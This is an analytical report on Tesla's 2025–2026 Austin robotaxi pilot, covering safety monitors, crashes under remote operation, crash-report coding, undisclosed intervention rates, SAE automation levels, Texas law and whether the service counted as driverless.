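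The monitors could see the surroundings directly, but they may have had very little time to react. If the car in the July crash accelerated from rest at a moderate 1 meter per second squared, it would have reached 8 mph in 3.6 seconds, after 6.4 meters. A monitor with a reaction time of 1.5 seconds would then have needed another 6.3 meters to stop it, even with hard braking. For the first second or two, a left turn across the street could also have looked like what the operator intended. By the time it was obviously wrong, the car may have been too close to the curb to stop before it.

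The request for help may have weakened the monitor's supervision, because someone who has just asked a colleague to take over has a reason to trust that colleague and wait. The operator may also have counted on the monitor to stop the car if something was wrong. Two safeguards are much better than one only if they fail independently. If a monitor and an operator each miss one error in ten, independently, both will miss one in a hundred. But if the monitor stops checking whenever the operator is driving, errors get through almost as often as with the operator alone. Nobody outside Tesla knows how closely either monitor was watching.

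It is also unclear whether the monitor could have stopped the car. "Stop in Lane" is a command to the car's own system, and Tesla has not said whether the command still works after a remote operator takes control.

It is also unclear where the monitors were sitting. O'Kane (2026), in *Tesla reveals two Robotaxi crashes involving teleoperators*, put the monitor behind the wheel in both cases, and Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* repeated this. The published narratives place a monitor in the car but don't specify the seat, and on city streets the monitors normally sat in the passenger seat. A monitor behind the wheel would have had a brake pedal, which would make both crashes harder to excuse. A monitor in the passenger seat would have been the only person with a direct view of the fence but unable to steer away from it.

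With no passengers waiting, the monitor could also have walked around to the driver's seat and driven the car, as one did during ARK Invest's ride in August 2025. Tesla may have preferred to practice remote recovery while it still had someone in the car, since it would need the technique once the monitors left. There is no direct evidence of this motive.

### How Tesla recorded who was driving

In the crash described in the January report, a remote operator was driving and a monitor was in the car. The report's coded fields are misleading without the narrative. Tesla listed its automated driving system as "Verified Engaged" and entered "None" for the type of driver or operator, which appears to describe a car driving itself with nobody responsible for it.

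The first entry may be correct under NHTSA's rules. A system counts as engaged if it was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash, and a remote operator can start from a standstill and hit a barricade well within that time. A report can therefore list the system as engaged even if the software wasn't driving at impact.

The same rule could keep some crashes out of the data. If the system counts as off while an operator is driving, Tesla would not have to report a crash that happened a minute after the operator took over. It is unclear whether Tesla counts the system as off in that case.

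The "None" entry is harder to defend. NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report* (2025), whose definitions date from the previous version of the order, defines "None" as meaning that no individual was responsible for any part of the driving task. It has a separate category for people outside the car who can provide remote driving, fallback or assistance, and another for remote staff combined with someone in the vehicle. The combined category seems to fit the January crash best.

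Tesla also entered "None" for the November 2025 crash in which a scooter hit a stopped robotaxi, although a monitor was aboard, according to Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026). That entry is consistent with Tesla's position that its software does the whole driving task and the monitor does none of it. But that position can't justify entering "None" when a remote operator is steering.

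### Later crashes under remote driving

Tesla first listed a remote operator in the operator-type field of a crash report after a crash in Houston in May 2026, according to Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a 'Robotaxi' in Houston, NHTSA data shows*. The car had stopped on a dead-end residential road. Platform Aeronaut's *Report 13781-15395* (2026) reproduces Tesla's account, in which the car went onto a grassy slope while receiving remote support, and the operator hit a hidden tree stump at 2 mph while trying to recover it. Tesla entered "Remote (Commercial / Test)" in the field but still listed its own system as "Verified Engaged".

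Two more crashes followed in August. In Dallas, a remote operator was moving a robotaxi forward from between a concrete mixer truck and a parked SUV when it hit the SUV at about 0.4 mph. In Austin, an operator driving a robotaxi through an alley hit a dumpster at about 1 mph. Tesla coded both as remote operation, according to UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control*.

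That makes five crashes involving a remote operator. Motorhead (2026) also counted five in NHTSA's data, out of 43 robotaxi crashes, in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, a November 2026 newsletter article highly critical of Tesla. Motorhead found that Tesla had failed to mark a remote operator in two of the five reports. This agrees with the individual cases, since two crashes came before the Houston crash, the first that Tesla coded as remote, and the two August crashes came after it.

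The last three crashes happened at 2 mph or less, compared with 8 and 9 mph for the first two. Tesla may have told its operators to drive more slowly, or the later cars may have been in tighter spaces.

Motorhead contrasted Tesla's five crashes with more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox since 2021, none of which describes a remote operator driving at the time of the crash. Waymo's and Zoox's remote staff don't drive the cars in ordinary service, so they can't have this kind of crash, and the contrast doesn't show that they are more skillful than Tesla's. If a remote adviser misleads the car's software and a crash follows, the software is still the driver.

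### Why the reports give no failure rate

Electrek pointed out that every remote intervention in Tesla's crash reports had ended in a collision. That is inevitable, because Tesla does not file a crash report when an operator frees a car without hitting anything. Tesla has not disclosed how many times operators have driven the cars, so the failure rate is unknown. Five crashes in 100 drives would be an alarming one in 20, while five in 50,000 would be one in 10,000.

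The same problem affects the monitors, whose successes are even less visible. One monitor stopped a robotaxi as a UPS truck backed toward it, and another stopped one before a railroad crossing. There was no collision to report in either case, and the public knows about them only because the passengers were enthusiasts who filmed or described their rides. At least nine of the 17 reported crashes happened with no passenger in the car, and if a monitor prevented a crash in an empty robotaxi, there would be no public record of it.

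Even some contact can go unreported. On 25 June 2025, the content creator Dirty Tesla thought his robotaxi's tire had touched a parked car, but the earliest of the 17 reported crashes was in July, so this incident is not among them. NHTSA's definition of a crash requires actual or alleged damage or injury, and a tire can touch a car without causing either.

The 15 crashes under the car's own control do not show how often the software would have crashed without a monitor. Electrek acknowledged in 2025 that there was no data on how many crashes the monitors had prevented. The more they prevented, the worse the software was than the list suggests. To estimate that number, outsiders would need to know how often monitors stopped the cars and what would probably have happened otherwise, but Tesla has published neither.

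## How much human help the cars needed

Tesla has never disclosed how often its Austin cars needed help from a person. The rate can't be calculated from riders' accounts, the crash reports and the mileage totals Tesla gave investors, but they put some limits on what it could be.

### What to count

Five measures would answer most of the question. Tesla has published none of them.

| Measure | What it would show | What Tesla has disclosed |
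|---|---|---|
| Monitor interventions per mile | How often someone in the car had to act | Nothing; an executive answered a question about them by discussing "incidents" |
| Remote sessions per trip | How often a car or rider needed outside help | Nothing |
| Share of sessions that changed the car's path | How much of that help affected the driving | Nothing |
| Minutes of remote driving | How long a person did the driving | Only that it happens in "rare cases" |
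| Staff on duty per car | How much labor the service used | Locations of the remote staff, but not their number |

No single measure shows how much human help the cars needed, because a company can trade one kind of help for another. If a car is programmed to stop whenever its software is uncertain, its monitor will seldom have to intervene, but a remote operator will often have to help. If it is programmed to keep driving in more of those situations, it will need the remote operator less often and the monitor more often. Either car could look nearly independent if Tesla published only the more flattering number.

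The counts also depend on how help is defined. Waymo's remote staff do everything from checking whether a car is clean, which is unrelated to driving, to suggesting a path around an obstacle, according to Waymo's letter to Markey. Monitors' stops also vary in how necessary they are. A monitor may stop the car to prevent a collision with a train, or out of nervousness about a truck that was going to wait. Tesla could estimate which stops were necessary by simulating what the car would have done next.

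Federal crash reporting doesn't fill the gap, because it covers only crashes, and NHTSA does not require companies to report how many vehicles they operate or how far they drive. The agency asked Tesla about the size of its fleet on 1 July 2025, according to Bloomberg's *NHTSA Staff Sought Ride in Tesla Robotaxis in Austin Last Month* (2025). Tesla answered that question in confidence, so the public doesn't have an official count of the cars.

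### Why the companies refused

Senator Markey asked the seven companies how many remote sessions they had per mile or per trip, and what proportion of those sessions changed the vehicle's driving plan. In Tesla's reply, Karen Steakley skipped the question. At the end, she said that answering some other questions would reveal "highly sensitive trade secrets and confidential business practices", and offered to discuss other ways to address Markey's concerns.

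The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey reported that the other six companies also withheld the figure. Interiano wrote only that the frequency "varies" at Aurora. May Mobility replied that its rate was changing quickly and that the numbers could be misleading without a standard definition.

Waymo gave the fullest explanation. Ryan McNamara, its head of operations, argued that the raw number of requests was "not material to understanding the performance" of the system. Waymo's cars may ask for advice even when they could confidently proceed. But he also argued that the figures would give competitors deep insight into Waymo's engineering progress.

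The claims that the number of help requests is uninformative and that it is too revealing to publish both have some merit. A raw count is a poor way to compare two companies, because their cars may request help at very different levels of uncertainty. It is much better for tracking one company's cars over time, as long as the rules for requesting help stay the same.

Some companies disclosed less sensitive information. McNamara told Markey that Waymo's requests per mile had fallen materially. Motional reported that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 percent of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6 percent now. This shows that Motional largely solved one problem, but not how often its cars need help. Tesla gave Markey neither a trend nor a breakdown.

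The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey considered Tesla's silence about how often its cars needed remote help especially concerning, partly because of the company's marketing history and partly because its remote operators may drive the cars. The second reason is stronger. The rate of remote help would show how often the software is unsure at companies whose remote staff can only advise, but at Tesla it would also help show how often a person takes over the driving.

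### Staff per car

Staffing is the only measure of human help that outsiders can partly work out. A monitor sat in every car carrying passengers, so the pilot had at least one employee on duty for each of those cars, plus an unknown number of remote operators.

Waymo told Markey in February 2026 that it had about 70 remote agents on duty at any given time for a fleet of more than 3,000 vehicles, or about one agent for every 43 cars. Each agent probably covers fewer cars on the road, since some are charging or parked. If 2,000 cars were typically in service, each agent would cover about 29. The count of 70 also excludes most of the people who support the fleet, such as mechanics and depot staff.

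Tesla's monitors watched continuously, while Waymo's agents respond to requests. These two kinds of work depend on the software in different ways, so comparing them doesn't show that Tesla's cars needed more than 40 times as much help as Waymo's.

When staff respond to requests, the amount of work depends on how often the cars call:

work per hour = number of cars × requests per car per hour × minutes per request

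If each of 43 cars calls once an hour and each call takes a minute, one agent has 43 minutes of work an hour, which leaves some slack for calls that arrive together. If better software halves the number of calls, the same agent can cover 86 cars. The number of agents therefore limits how much help the cars can be getting.

Each car has one monitor until Tesla decides to take the monitors out, whether the car needs help every mile or every 10,000 miles. The ratio of monitors to cars is therefore a much better indicator of Tesla's confidence in the cars than of how much help they need.

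Waymo's figures allow a rough calculation of that limit. Seventy agents on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, and Waymo provides about 400,000 trips in that time. That is 106 seconds of staff time per trip, including time spent waiting for requests, so a Waymo car gets at most about two minutes of an agent's attention on an average trip.

Even a fleet with one agent for every 43 cars could need help often. If a typical session took 30 seconds, the same staff could handle up to three and a half sessions per trip. The ratio shows only that the cars don't need people for long.

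The same calculation is much less informative for Tesla. Fortune put the first month's service at 7,000 miles over 31 days with roughly a dozen cars, or about 19 miles per car per day. If Tesla had staffed all 12 cars throughout the 18-hour service day, the monitors would have worked 216 hours a day for about 226 miles. That is about one mile per hour of work, compared with about 340 for Waymo's agents. Tesla may not have kept every car staffed all day, but much of the difference would come from cars sitting idle between rides. With more riders, Tesla's labor per mile would have fallen even if the software had stayed the same.

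### What Tesla told investors

On its earnings call of 23 July 2025, Tesla came closest to giving a rate of human help. The analyst Emmanuel Rosner asked how many vehicles Tesla was operating, how far they had driven and how many safety-critical interventions there had been. According to AlphaStreet's transcript, Ashok Elluswamy, who leads the program, replied that the service had covered more than 7,000 miles with a "handful of vehicles" and "no notable safety critical incidents". Investing.com's transcript also has "incidents" rather than "interventions", so the word is probably not a transcription error.

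Rosner had asked about interventions, which can be frequent even in a fleet with no incidents, because a successful intervention prevents an incident. Monitors had already stopped cars for the reversing UPS truck and at the railroad crossing, and Fortune had reported the railroad case three days before the call. Elluswamy's statement can be accurate only if "notable safety critical incidents" excludes dangerous situations that a monitor ended in time.

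Elluswamy then mentioned another kind of intervention: Tesla was restricting the cars to 40 mph, and if a car was going to take a faster road, "we can stop the vehicle". He described these stops as a matter of convenience rather than safety. He did not say whether a monitor, a remote operator or the software made them, or how many there had been. If people made them, the software was sometimes choosing roads outside its operating limits, and staff had to keep the cars off those roads.

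### How much 7,000 miles can show

Even if Elluswamy's statement was correct in the broadest sense and nothing dangerous happened in the month's 7,000 miles, the 3/*n* rule used for the first day's rides gives a 95 percent upper limit of about one dangerous event every 2,300 miles. A motorist who drives 12,000 miles a year would have about five a year at that rate. The rule works because the chance of seeing no events at a constant rate of *r* per mile is e^(−7,000*r*), which falls to 5 percent when 7,000*r* is about 3.

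But the car needed its monitor in two known cases that month, the UPS truck and the railroad crossing. Two cases in 7,000 miles is one every 3,500 miles, and by the same method, the true rate could be as high as one every 1,100 miles. Even that higher rate assumes there were no other cases, which outsiders can't check.

Volunteers logged one critical takeover every 340 miles in customers' Teslas. At that rate, the Austin monitors would have faced about 20 critical moments in 7,000 miles. The true number may well have been lower, partly because owners may take over earlier than a monitor would. But even with all 20, Tesla could have reported no incidents if the monitors stopped the cars in time or the software recovered.

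### The July crashes

Tesla's crash reports, another check on Elluswamy's statement, list three crashes in July 2025. Carscoops noted that the data dated all three to 1 July, but that they appeared to have happened at different times that month. NHTSA publishes only the month and year of each crash, so the public data don't show which ones came before the call.

At least one of the three July crashes probably happened by July 23, the day of the call. Only eight days of the month remained after that. If each crash was equally likely to happen on any day in July, the chance that all three came after the call is (8/31)³, or about 2 percent.

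The statement could be true even if a crash had happened before the call. According to Electrek's summary of the reports, two of the three crashes involved an SUV hitting the robotaxi from behind, and Tesla could reasonably leave these out of an account of its software's mistakes. Leaving out the remote operator's crash into the fence would be harder to justify, because a Tesla employee caused it and it injured someone. On the same assumption, there is about a 74 percent chance that this crash had happened by the day of the call. Elluswamy may not have known about it, or may not have considered an 8 mph collision notable.

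### The October figures

TechSpot reported that at the next earnings call, in October 2025, Tesla put the Austin fleet's total distance at about 250,000 miles. The first month accounted for less than 3 percent of that. Webull's *Tesla (TSLA) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* summarizes these as "unsupervised" miles and contrasts them with more than a million "supervised" miles in the San Francisco Bay Area. Both services had an employee in the car, and the main difference was which seat the employee sat in.

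TechSpot calculated a rate of about one crash every 62,500 miles, based on the four crashes then on record. But crash reports reach the public late, and Alvarez's full list has seven crashes, three in July and four in September. Over the same distance, that is about one every 36,000 miles.

Neither number measures human help, since a good crash rate could come from capable software, from busy monitors or from both.

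### Caution or dependence

Tesla's supporters can explain the heavy staffing as ordinary caution. Musk said on the July call that Tesla was being "paranoid about safety", according to AlphaStreet. In October he said the company was "obviously being very cautious about the deployment", according to Engadget's *Tesla's profits plunge despite record revenue and deliveries*. Waymo also had at least one employee per car while it tested in Austin with safety drivers.

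The statistics support this explanation better than Musk's assurances do. Tesla would have needed to drive about 300,000 miles without a serious failure to show with 95 percent confidence that its cars would have fewer than one per 100,000 miles. Its Austin fleet had not driven that far by late October. Even if the software was that reliable, Tesla could not yet have known it from the service itself, and a careful company would have kept the monitors.

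Tesla also had evidence from its customers, who, according to Webull, had driven 6 billion miles with the supervised version of Full Self-Driving by October. Those miles are useful for finding faults, but a driver could always take over, and many of the miles were driven on older software.

Critics see the monitors as a sign that the cars could not yet drive unsupervised. Elias Martinez, who hosts the volunteer tracking project, argued in Fortune that the near miss at the railroad crossing proved the software was nowhere near safe enough to run without monitors. He thought this also explained why the service had not grown. Each additional car needed another monitor, so Tesla had a strong financial reason to remove the monitors as soon as it could.

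The railroad crossing incident shows that the software sometimes needed a monitor, but not how often. The slow growth may have had other causes, such as the time needed to check new streets or train remote staff.

TechSpot suggested a third explanation, that Texas regulations required a monitor in the car. If so, the monitor's presence would not be evidence of how well the software worked. But this explanation is unlikely, because Waymo was already carrying passengers in Austin with nobody in the front seats.

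Tesla could also have been cautious and still have depended on the monitors. A company should be cautious if its cars make a dangerous mistake every few thousand miles, or if it doesn't know how often they make one. How much the cars needed the monitors remains in dispute. The most useful evidence would be a monthly count of the monitors' stops, with an estimate of how many were necessary. If five stops were necessary over 250,000 miles, or one every 50,000 miles, the monitors would look like a precaution. If 500 were necessary, or one every 500 miles, the service could not have run safely without them. Tesla would have to compare the same streets and hours from month to month, because it kept enlarging the service area.

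The most informative figure about the remote operators would be how often a car was waiting somewhere dangerous when its request for help went unanswered for several minutes. That would show whether remote help was necessary for safety or mainly saved time.

Knowing Tesla's rule for removing monitors would also help establish whether it kept them out of caution or because the cars needed them. Tesla was being cautious if the cars already met a fixed safety target in June 2025, but it was depending on the monitors if the cars didn't meet that target until 2026.

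The monitors' departure in 2026 doesn't show which explanation is right, because they would eventually have left under either one. It also makes the remote staff more important in judging how much help the cars need. If Tesla replaced each monitor with someone watching the same car from a desk, the service still uses as much labor as before. If a few operators now answer calls from the whole fleet, the cars need much less attention than they received in 2025. Tesla could show which is true, without revealing anything about its software, by publishing how many operators are on duty and how many cars are on the road.

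## Whether the service was driverless

### What Tesla promised and what it called the service

Five months before the launch, Musk told investors that Tesla was confident of offering "unsupervised, no one in the car, full self-driving in Austin in June" (Mathews, 2025, *Elon Musk says Tesla paid robotaxi service launching in Austin in June*). He added that this was "not some far-off mythical situation" (IoT World Today, *Tesla Self-Driving Taxis Launching in Austin in June*). In 2019, he had wrongly predicted a million robotaxis on the road by 2020 (Mathews, 2025, *Questions swirl as Tesla nears Austin launch day*).

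By June, however, Tesla was offering its first riders "an autonomous ride" with a safety monitor in the front right seat. EVANNEX's *Tesla invites Robotaxi Early Access riders, service begins on 22nd June* reproduced the invitation email, and Reuters' *Tesla invites select few to Texas robotaxi trial* (2025) reported the same arrangement the day before the launch, so Tesla did not hide the monitors from riders or the public.

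On the July earnings call, Musk celebrated Tesla's first drives "with no one in the driver's seat", according to MarketBeat. This was a narrower claim than the empty car he had promised in January. In its shareholder update that day, Tesla wrote that it had launched with a "safety rider" and would "eventually" operate without one. Fortune pointed out that the company gave no timetable for removing the rider.

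In a footnote to the same update, Tesla used "autonomous" more strictly, warning that Full Self-Driving (Supervised) requires active driver supervision and "does not make the vehicle autonomous". By that standard, Tesla could call the Austin cars autonomous only if they did not need their monitors.

In a March 2026 letter to Senator Markey, Tesla described its Austin operation as a "fully autonomous rideshare service" that had been running since June 2025. For the first seven months, every car carrying passengers had an employee in it. Waymo also called its service fully autonomous in a letter to Markey. Its remote staff don't drive the cars in ordinary service, while Tesla's may do so as a last resort.

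Neither company's cars could drive everywhere, so neither met SAE International's definition of full automation, which is Level 5. SAE considers it incorrect to call even a Level 4 vehicle "fully automated" if it can only drive within a geofenced city center.

### Four meanings of "driverless"

People who argue about whether the pilot was driverless often define the word differently. It can mean that nobody is in the driver's seat, nobody from the company is in the car, nobody is supervising, or nobody is able to drive the car. The table applies each definition to Tesla's pilot and three other services.

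| Service | Nobody in the driver's seat | Nobody from the company in the car | Nobody supervising | Nobody able to drive the car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla in Austin, June 2025 | True | False | False | False |
| Tesla in the San Francisco Bay Area, 2025 | False | False | False | False |
| Tesla in Austin, August 2026 | True | Apparently true | Unknown | False |
| Waymo in Austin, early 2026 | True | True | True, by Waymo's account | False |

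The empty driver's seat made the Austin cars different from an ordinary Tesla, because nobody inside could instantly correct the steering while the car was moving, whereas an owner using Full Self-Driving can. But even in the sense of having an empty driver's seat, the service was no longer entirely driverless from 1 September 2025, when Tesla put its monitors behind the wheel for highway trips.

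Musk had promised a service with no staff aboard, and the pilot was not driverless in that sense. This sense also matters most commercially, because an employee in the passenger seat costs about as much as one behind the wheel. Fortune argued that investors didn't want another Uber and that Tesla's business model required it to remove the monitors.

Supervision matters most for safety because it determines who has to notice when the software makes a mistake. In June 2025 that was the monitor's job. Once Tesla began removing the monitors, it was harder to tell whether anyone was supervising, because a supervisor could be outside the car. Other cars followed the first robotaxis that ran without monitors. If anyone in those cars could stop the robotaxis, Tesla had only moved the supervision to another vehicle.

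The last meaning is the strictest and the least useful. Tesla's Model Ys and Waymo's Jaguars have steering wheels and pedals, so anyone who gets into the driver's seat could drive them. Tesla's remote operators could also drive its cars at low speed. A Cybercab, which has no wheel or pedals, would meet this definition only if Tesla also gave up remote driving. But being able to move a stranded car is an advantage, and a company shouldn't have to give it up for its service to count as driverless.

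### Which SAE level applied

Tesla did not publicly state the Austin cars' SAE automation level before the launch. In May 2025, Austin's transportation department told Mathews that it did not know whether the system Tesla was testing in the city was Level 2, 3 or 4. Koopman also listed the level among the questions Tesla had yet to answer.

Tesla had been more specific in California, where in April it sent the state's public utilities regulator a copy of a notice to employees that described the software in its robotaxi tests as "an SAE Level 2 system that enforces driver attention". Tesla had no permit to test a Level 3 system in California, so it had a legal reason to call the software Level 2. Richard Bishop, a consultant who publishes an annual report on robotaxis, told Mathews that Tesla would be as conservative as possible in such statements and that the notice might not be a good guide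 to what the software could do.

Tesla's later description of the Austin software in its letter to Markey suggests Level 4. This does not necessarily contradict the earlier one, because SAE International allows one system to provide features at different levels. Tesla could therefore design a supervised feature for California and an unsupervised one for Texas. But the labels also suited what each state allowed, so they are weak evidence of how well the software drove.

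The argument that the service was Level 4 relies on the rule that a car's automation level depends on how its system is designed to operate, even while a test driver is supervising. Under that rule, neither a monitor nor a stop control makes a car Level 2. SAE International, for example, describes Level 4 vehicles in which ordinary passengers can demand a stop by pulling an emergency lever.

Driving mistakes don't automatically lower a system's automation level. Electrek argued that Tesla had basically put its supervised software on the road with employees watching from the passenger seat. It described Full Self-Driving as Level 2 because the software could not drive reliably over tens of thousands of miles. Poor reliability is a good reason to keep a supervisor, but SAE International assigns levels by what a system is designed to do. A system designed for Level 4 can drive badly and still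 be Level 4.

Critics can reply that a Level 4 label then means very little. Any company could design an unreliable prototype for Level 4, put an employee in it and use the label. SAE International warns that its levels imply no judgment about performance. Someone deciding whether to ride in a robotaxi wants to know whether it would be safe without the employee. If it needs a person watching to operate safely, it has not demonstrated Level 4 performance, whatever its designers intended. Barbara Wendling goes further. In her view, a system that needs constant human attention is not an ADS, which would rule out the label for a car designed to rely on the monitor.

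Both arguments can be right, because one is about design and the other about performance. It would help most to know what Tesla relied on when it decided to carry passengers. Suppose its engineers had estimated that the cars would have a serious crash every 20,000 miles without a monitor and every 500,000 miles with one. If Tesla approved the launch because of the second number, the service depended on human supervision, even if the long-term design was Level 4. If Tesla would have launched with the first number, or if that number had been much higher, the monitor was an additional precaution. Before the launch, Koopman asked what criteria Tesla was using to decide whether the cars were safe enough to release, but Tesla has not published them.

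SAE International also defines "driverless operation", a more useful term here than an automation level. It means that an ADS is operating a vehicle that is empty or whose occupants are neither drivers nor ready to take over from the driver's seat. The monitors did not sit in the driver's seat on city streets, so whether the cars were in driverless operation depends on whether the monitors were drivers.

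A monitor sitting on the right could still count as a driver, as does a person who parks a car by key fob from the back seat. Tesla put its monitors there to watch the road and act, which is not expected of a passenger, though it could argue that they could do little more than a passenger with an emergency lever. SAE International also calls the person who supervises a Level 4 system during a road test a "test driver". The most natural reading is that the Austin cars may have had Level 4 software but were not in driverless operation while a monitor was supervising them.

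### What fallback evidence would show

To qualify as Level 4, the Austin cars had to be able to perform their own fallback every time they needed one. SAE International allows a Level 4 system to stop the car in its lane after some failures. A robotaxi that stopped in the street and waited for help could therefore have completed its fallback correctly, even if it blocked traffic.

A Level 4 vehicle can also be driven remotely in some circumstances. In one of SAE International's examples, a Level 4 delivery vehicle on a campus has a failure and parks at the side of the road, and a remote driver then returns it to its yard. The vehicle made itself safe before the person took over. But a system that occasionally relies on a remote person to perform the fallback is Level 3.

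Tesla's description is consistent with either level. In its letter to Markey, Tesla wrote that its remote assistance roles "play a critical part in supporting vehicle safety". If an operator moves a car that is blocking a driveway, the system may already have finished its fallback, but it has not if the car has stopped across a railroad track. To tell these cases apart, an outsider would need to know where each car was when an operator began to drive it.

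Another test is whether the software monitored and enforced its own operating limits, as SAE International expects of Level 3 and Level 4 systems. Elluswamy did not say whether the software or a person would stop a robotaxi that was about to take a road faster than 40 mph. If a monitor or remote operator did, the software had missed a limit that a Level 4 system should enforce itself. This would be less damaging to Tesla's case if the 40 mph rule was a temporary company policy and the software could handle faster roads.

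The best-known interventions don't show whether the cars could perform a fallback. When a robotaxi moved toward the reversing UPS truck, apparently nothing had broken. The software made a mistake in ordinary driving, and if a system doesn't detect its mistake, there is nothing to trigger a fallback. Tesla would therefore need to show both that the cars drove well enough without a monitor and that they could stop safely when something failed.

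Tesla could test the second ability directly by having engineers block a camera, shut down a computer or cut the data connection during a drive. They would tell the monitor not to help unless a crash was imminent, and record where the car stopped. Ordinary service would produce too few failures for a reliable test. If something failed once every 10,000 miles, the roughly 250,000 miles that Tesla reported by October 2025 would include about 25 failures. Even if the cars had handled all 25 perfectly, the 3/*n* rule would only put the share they mishandle below about 12 percent. The one safe-stop maneuver in the published crash narratives followed a punctured tire, and the car hit a curb while pulling over.

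### Texas law when the service opened

A 2017 Texas law let a car operate with no person inside and no licensed human operator while its automated driving system was engaged. Tesla needed no special permit from the state, but its cars had to be registered, insured, equipped with a recording device and capable of obeying traffic laws.

The 2017 law treated the owner of the automated driving system as the car's operator for enforcing traffic laws, even if the owner was not in the car. In Austin, the owner was presumably Tesla. If police had ticketed Maurer's robotaxi for driving in the oncoming lane, the company rather than the monitor would have been responsible. The rule did not determine who would pay for an injury.

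These rules applied only to a system that could do the whole driving task and its own fallback without human supervision or intervention, which is close to SAE International's Level 4. Tesla's seating arrangement was therefore legal only if the software was more than a Level 2 system. A car with Level 2 software would still have needed a human operator, and an employee without a steering wheel or pedals would have been poorly placed to do that job. Texas did not test a company's software before the company put it on the road, so Tesla could operate lawfully without anyone outside the company having confirmed what its system could do.

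Texas cities could not regulate automated cars because the state had reserved that power. A spokesman for Austin's transportation department told Mathews that the city had no power under Texas law to make Tesla provide information before the launch. In late May, neither his department nor the fire department had received Tesla's guide for emergency crews, which explains how to deal with a robotaxi that has crashed or is blocking the way. Waymo and Zoox told Mathews that they contact local responders before they begin testing in a city.

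Tesla cooperated with Austin voluntarily. Its engineers had been in regular contact with the city since 2024, and in May they drove a robotaxi alongside emergency vehicles on a closed street. Andre Jordan, a division chief at the fire department, told Mathews that Tesla had made four changes to its launch plans that reassured his department, but he would not describe them. The monitors may have been one of the changes, but there is no direct evidence of this.

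### The law signed two days before the launch

On 20 June 2025, Governor Greg Abbott signed Senate Bill 2807, which requires companies to get state authorization before operating automated vehicles commercially without a human driver. Jalopnik's *Tesla's Robotaxi Tech Is So Revolutionary* reported that the system must qualify as Level 4 or 5 and that the company must show the vehicle can come to a safe stop after a failure. The company must also provide a plan for dealing with emergency crews, and the state can revoke its authorization if the vehicles prove unsafe.

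The law took effect on 1 September 2025, ten weeks after Tesla's launch. A group of Democratic state lawmakers had asked Tesla to wait until then. According to Smart Cities Dive, they wrote that a delay would be "in the best interest of public safety" and would help build public trust in Tesla's operations. Tesla did not answer when Smart Cities Dive asked whether it would comply with the new rules.

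The lawmakers' concern was reasonable, because the legislature had just decided that driverless services must meet conditions on fallback and emergency response, and Tesla was about to open one before the state could enforce them. Tesla's best answer is that existing law allowed the service and that the company was starting with a small fleet and an employee in every car. Waymo was also carrying passengers in Austin under the same law, with nobody in the front seats.

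A short delay would also have achieved less than the lawmakers may have hoped. The Texas Department of Motor Vehicles had to write detailed rules before the requirement took effect, and companies did not need an authorization until May 2026. By then Tesla had been running some cars without monitors for four months.

The new law does not require a human in the car either. It regulates companies that want to operate without a human driver. On the day it took effect, Tesla moved its monitors behind the wheel for highway trips. The higher speed on highways is a better explanation for the move than the law, because the authorization rule was not yet in force and monitors generally stayed in the passenger seat on city streets, where the law's requirements would also have applied. Jalopnik, however, argued that the move made the monitors the legal drivers and so let Tesla avoid the new requirements,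 and Electrek also thought the timing might have more to do with regulation than with highways.

Tesla eventually got authorization, and by October 2026 Texas records listed 449 Cybercabs and 362 Model Ys that it could operate without a driver. This supports the company's claim to have a driverless service in 2026, but by then the cars' software had been updated for more than a year, so the records do not establish what the first cars could do.

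### The dispute over the label

Tesla's defenders have a good argument that the software was the driver. It steered, braked and accelerated on almost every trip, and the monitor could not touch the controls. The monitor was like a driving examiner, who sits in the passenger seat, watches the road and can end the test, but is not considered the driver. Wedbush analyst Dan Ives told clients after his ride that the service had "lit the spark for autonomous driving", according to Fortune.

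The comparison with an examiner also supports the critics' case. An examiner is in the car because nobody has yet established that the candidate can drive safely alone. Bryant Walker Smith makes a similar point about supervised rides.

Defenders can reply that close supervision is a normal first step for a robotaxi company. Andrew Rocco, a stock strategist at Zacks Investment Research, told Smart Cities Dive that he expected "a lot of supervision" for the first few months because Musk wanted to be sure the software was safe. Mathews noted that many of Tesla's rivals had begun with employees in the passenger or back seat, or carried only employees' friends and families. If those companies were developing driverless cars, it seems unfair to deny Tesla the same description for taking the same precaution.

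Critics answer that Tesla applied the label at an earlier stage than Waymo did, which they can object to even if they accept the use of monitors. Waymo had finished testing without a safety driver before it opened its commercial service in Austin. Tesla began charging passengers while an employee still rode in every car, and it later counted those months as part of a "fully autonomous" service.

Tesla's openness about the monitors is a partial defense. The invitations mentioned them, and riders could see the person in the front seat. But the label also mattered to investors. Mathews reports that Ives had told clients in May that "the vast majority of valuation upside" for Tesla depended on its plans for autonomy, with the Austin launch as a key step. An investor who took "fully autonomous" to mean that Tesla no longer had to pay someone to ride in each car would have been badly mistaken about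 the economics of the business.

Both sides' views about safety also somewhat weaken their views about whether the service was driverless. Critics who say that the monitors had too little control concede that the software was driving with little effective backup, which makes the cars more driverless in Koopman's sense. If the monitors kept passengers safe, as some defenders say, then the software needed supervision.
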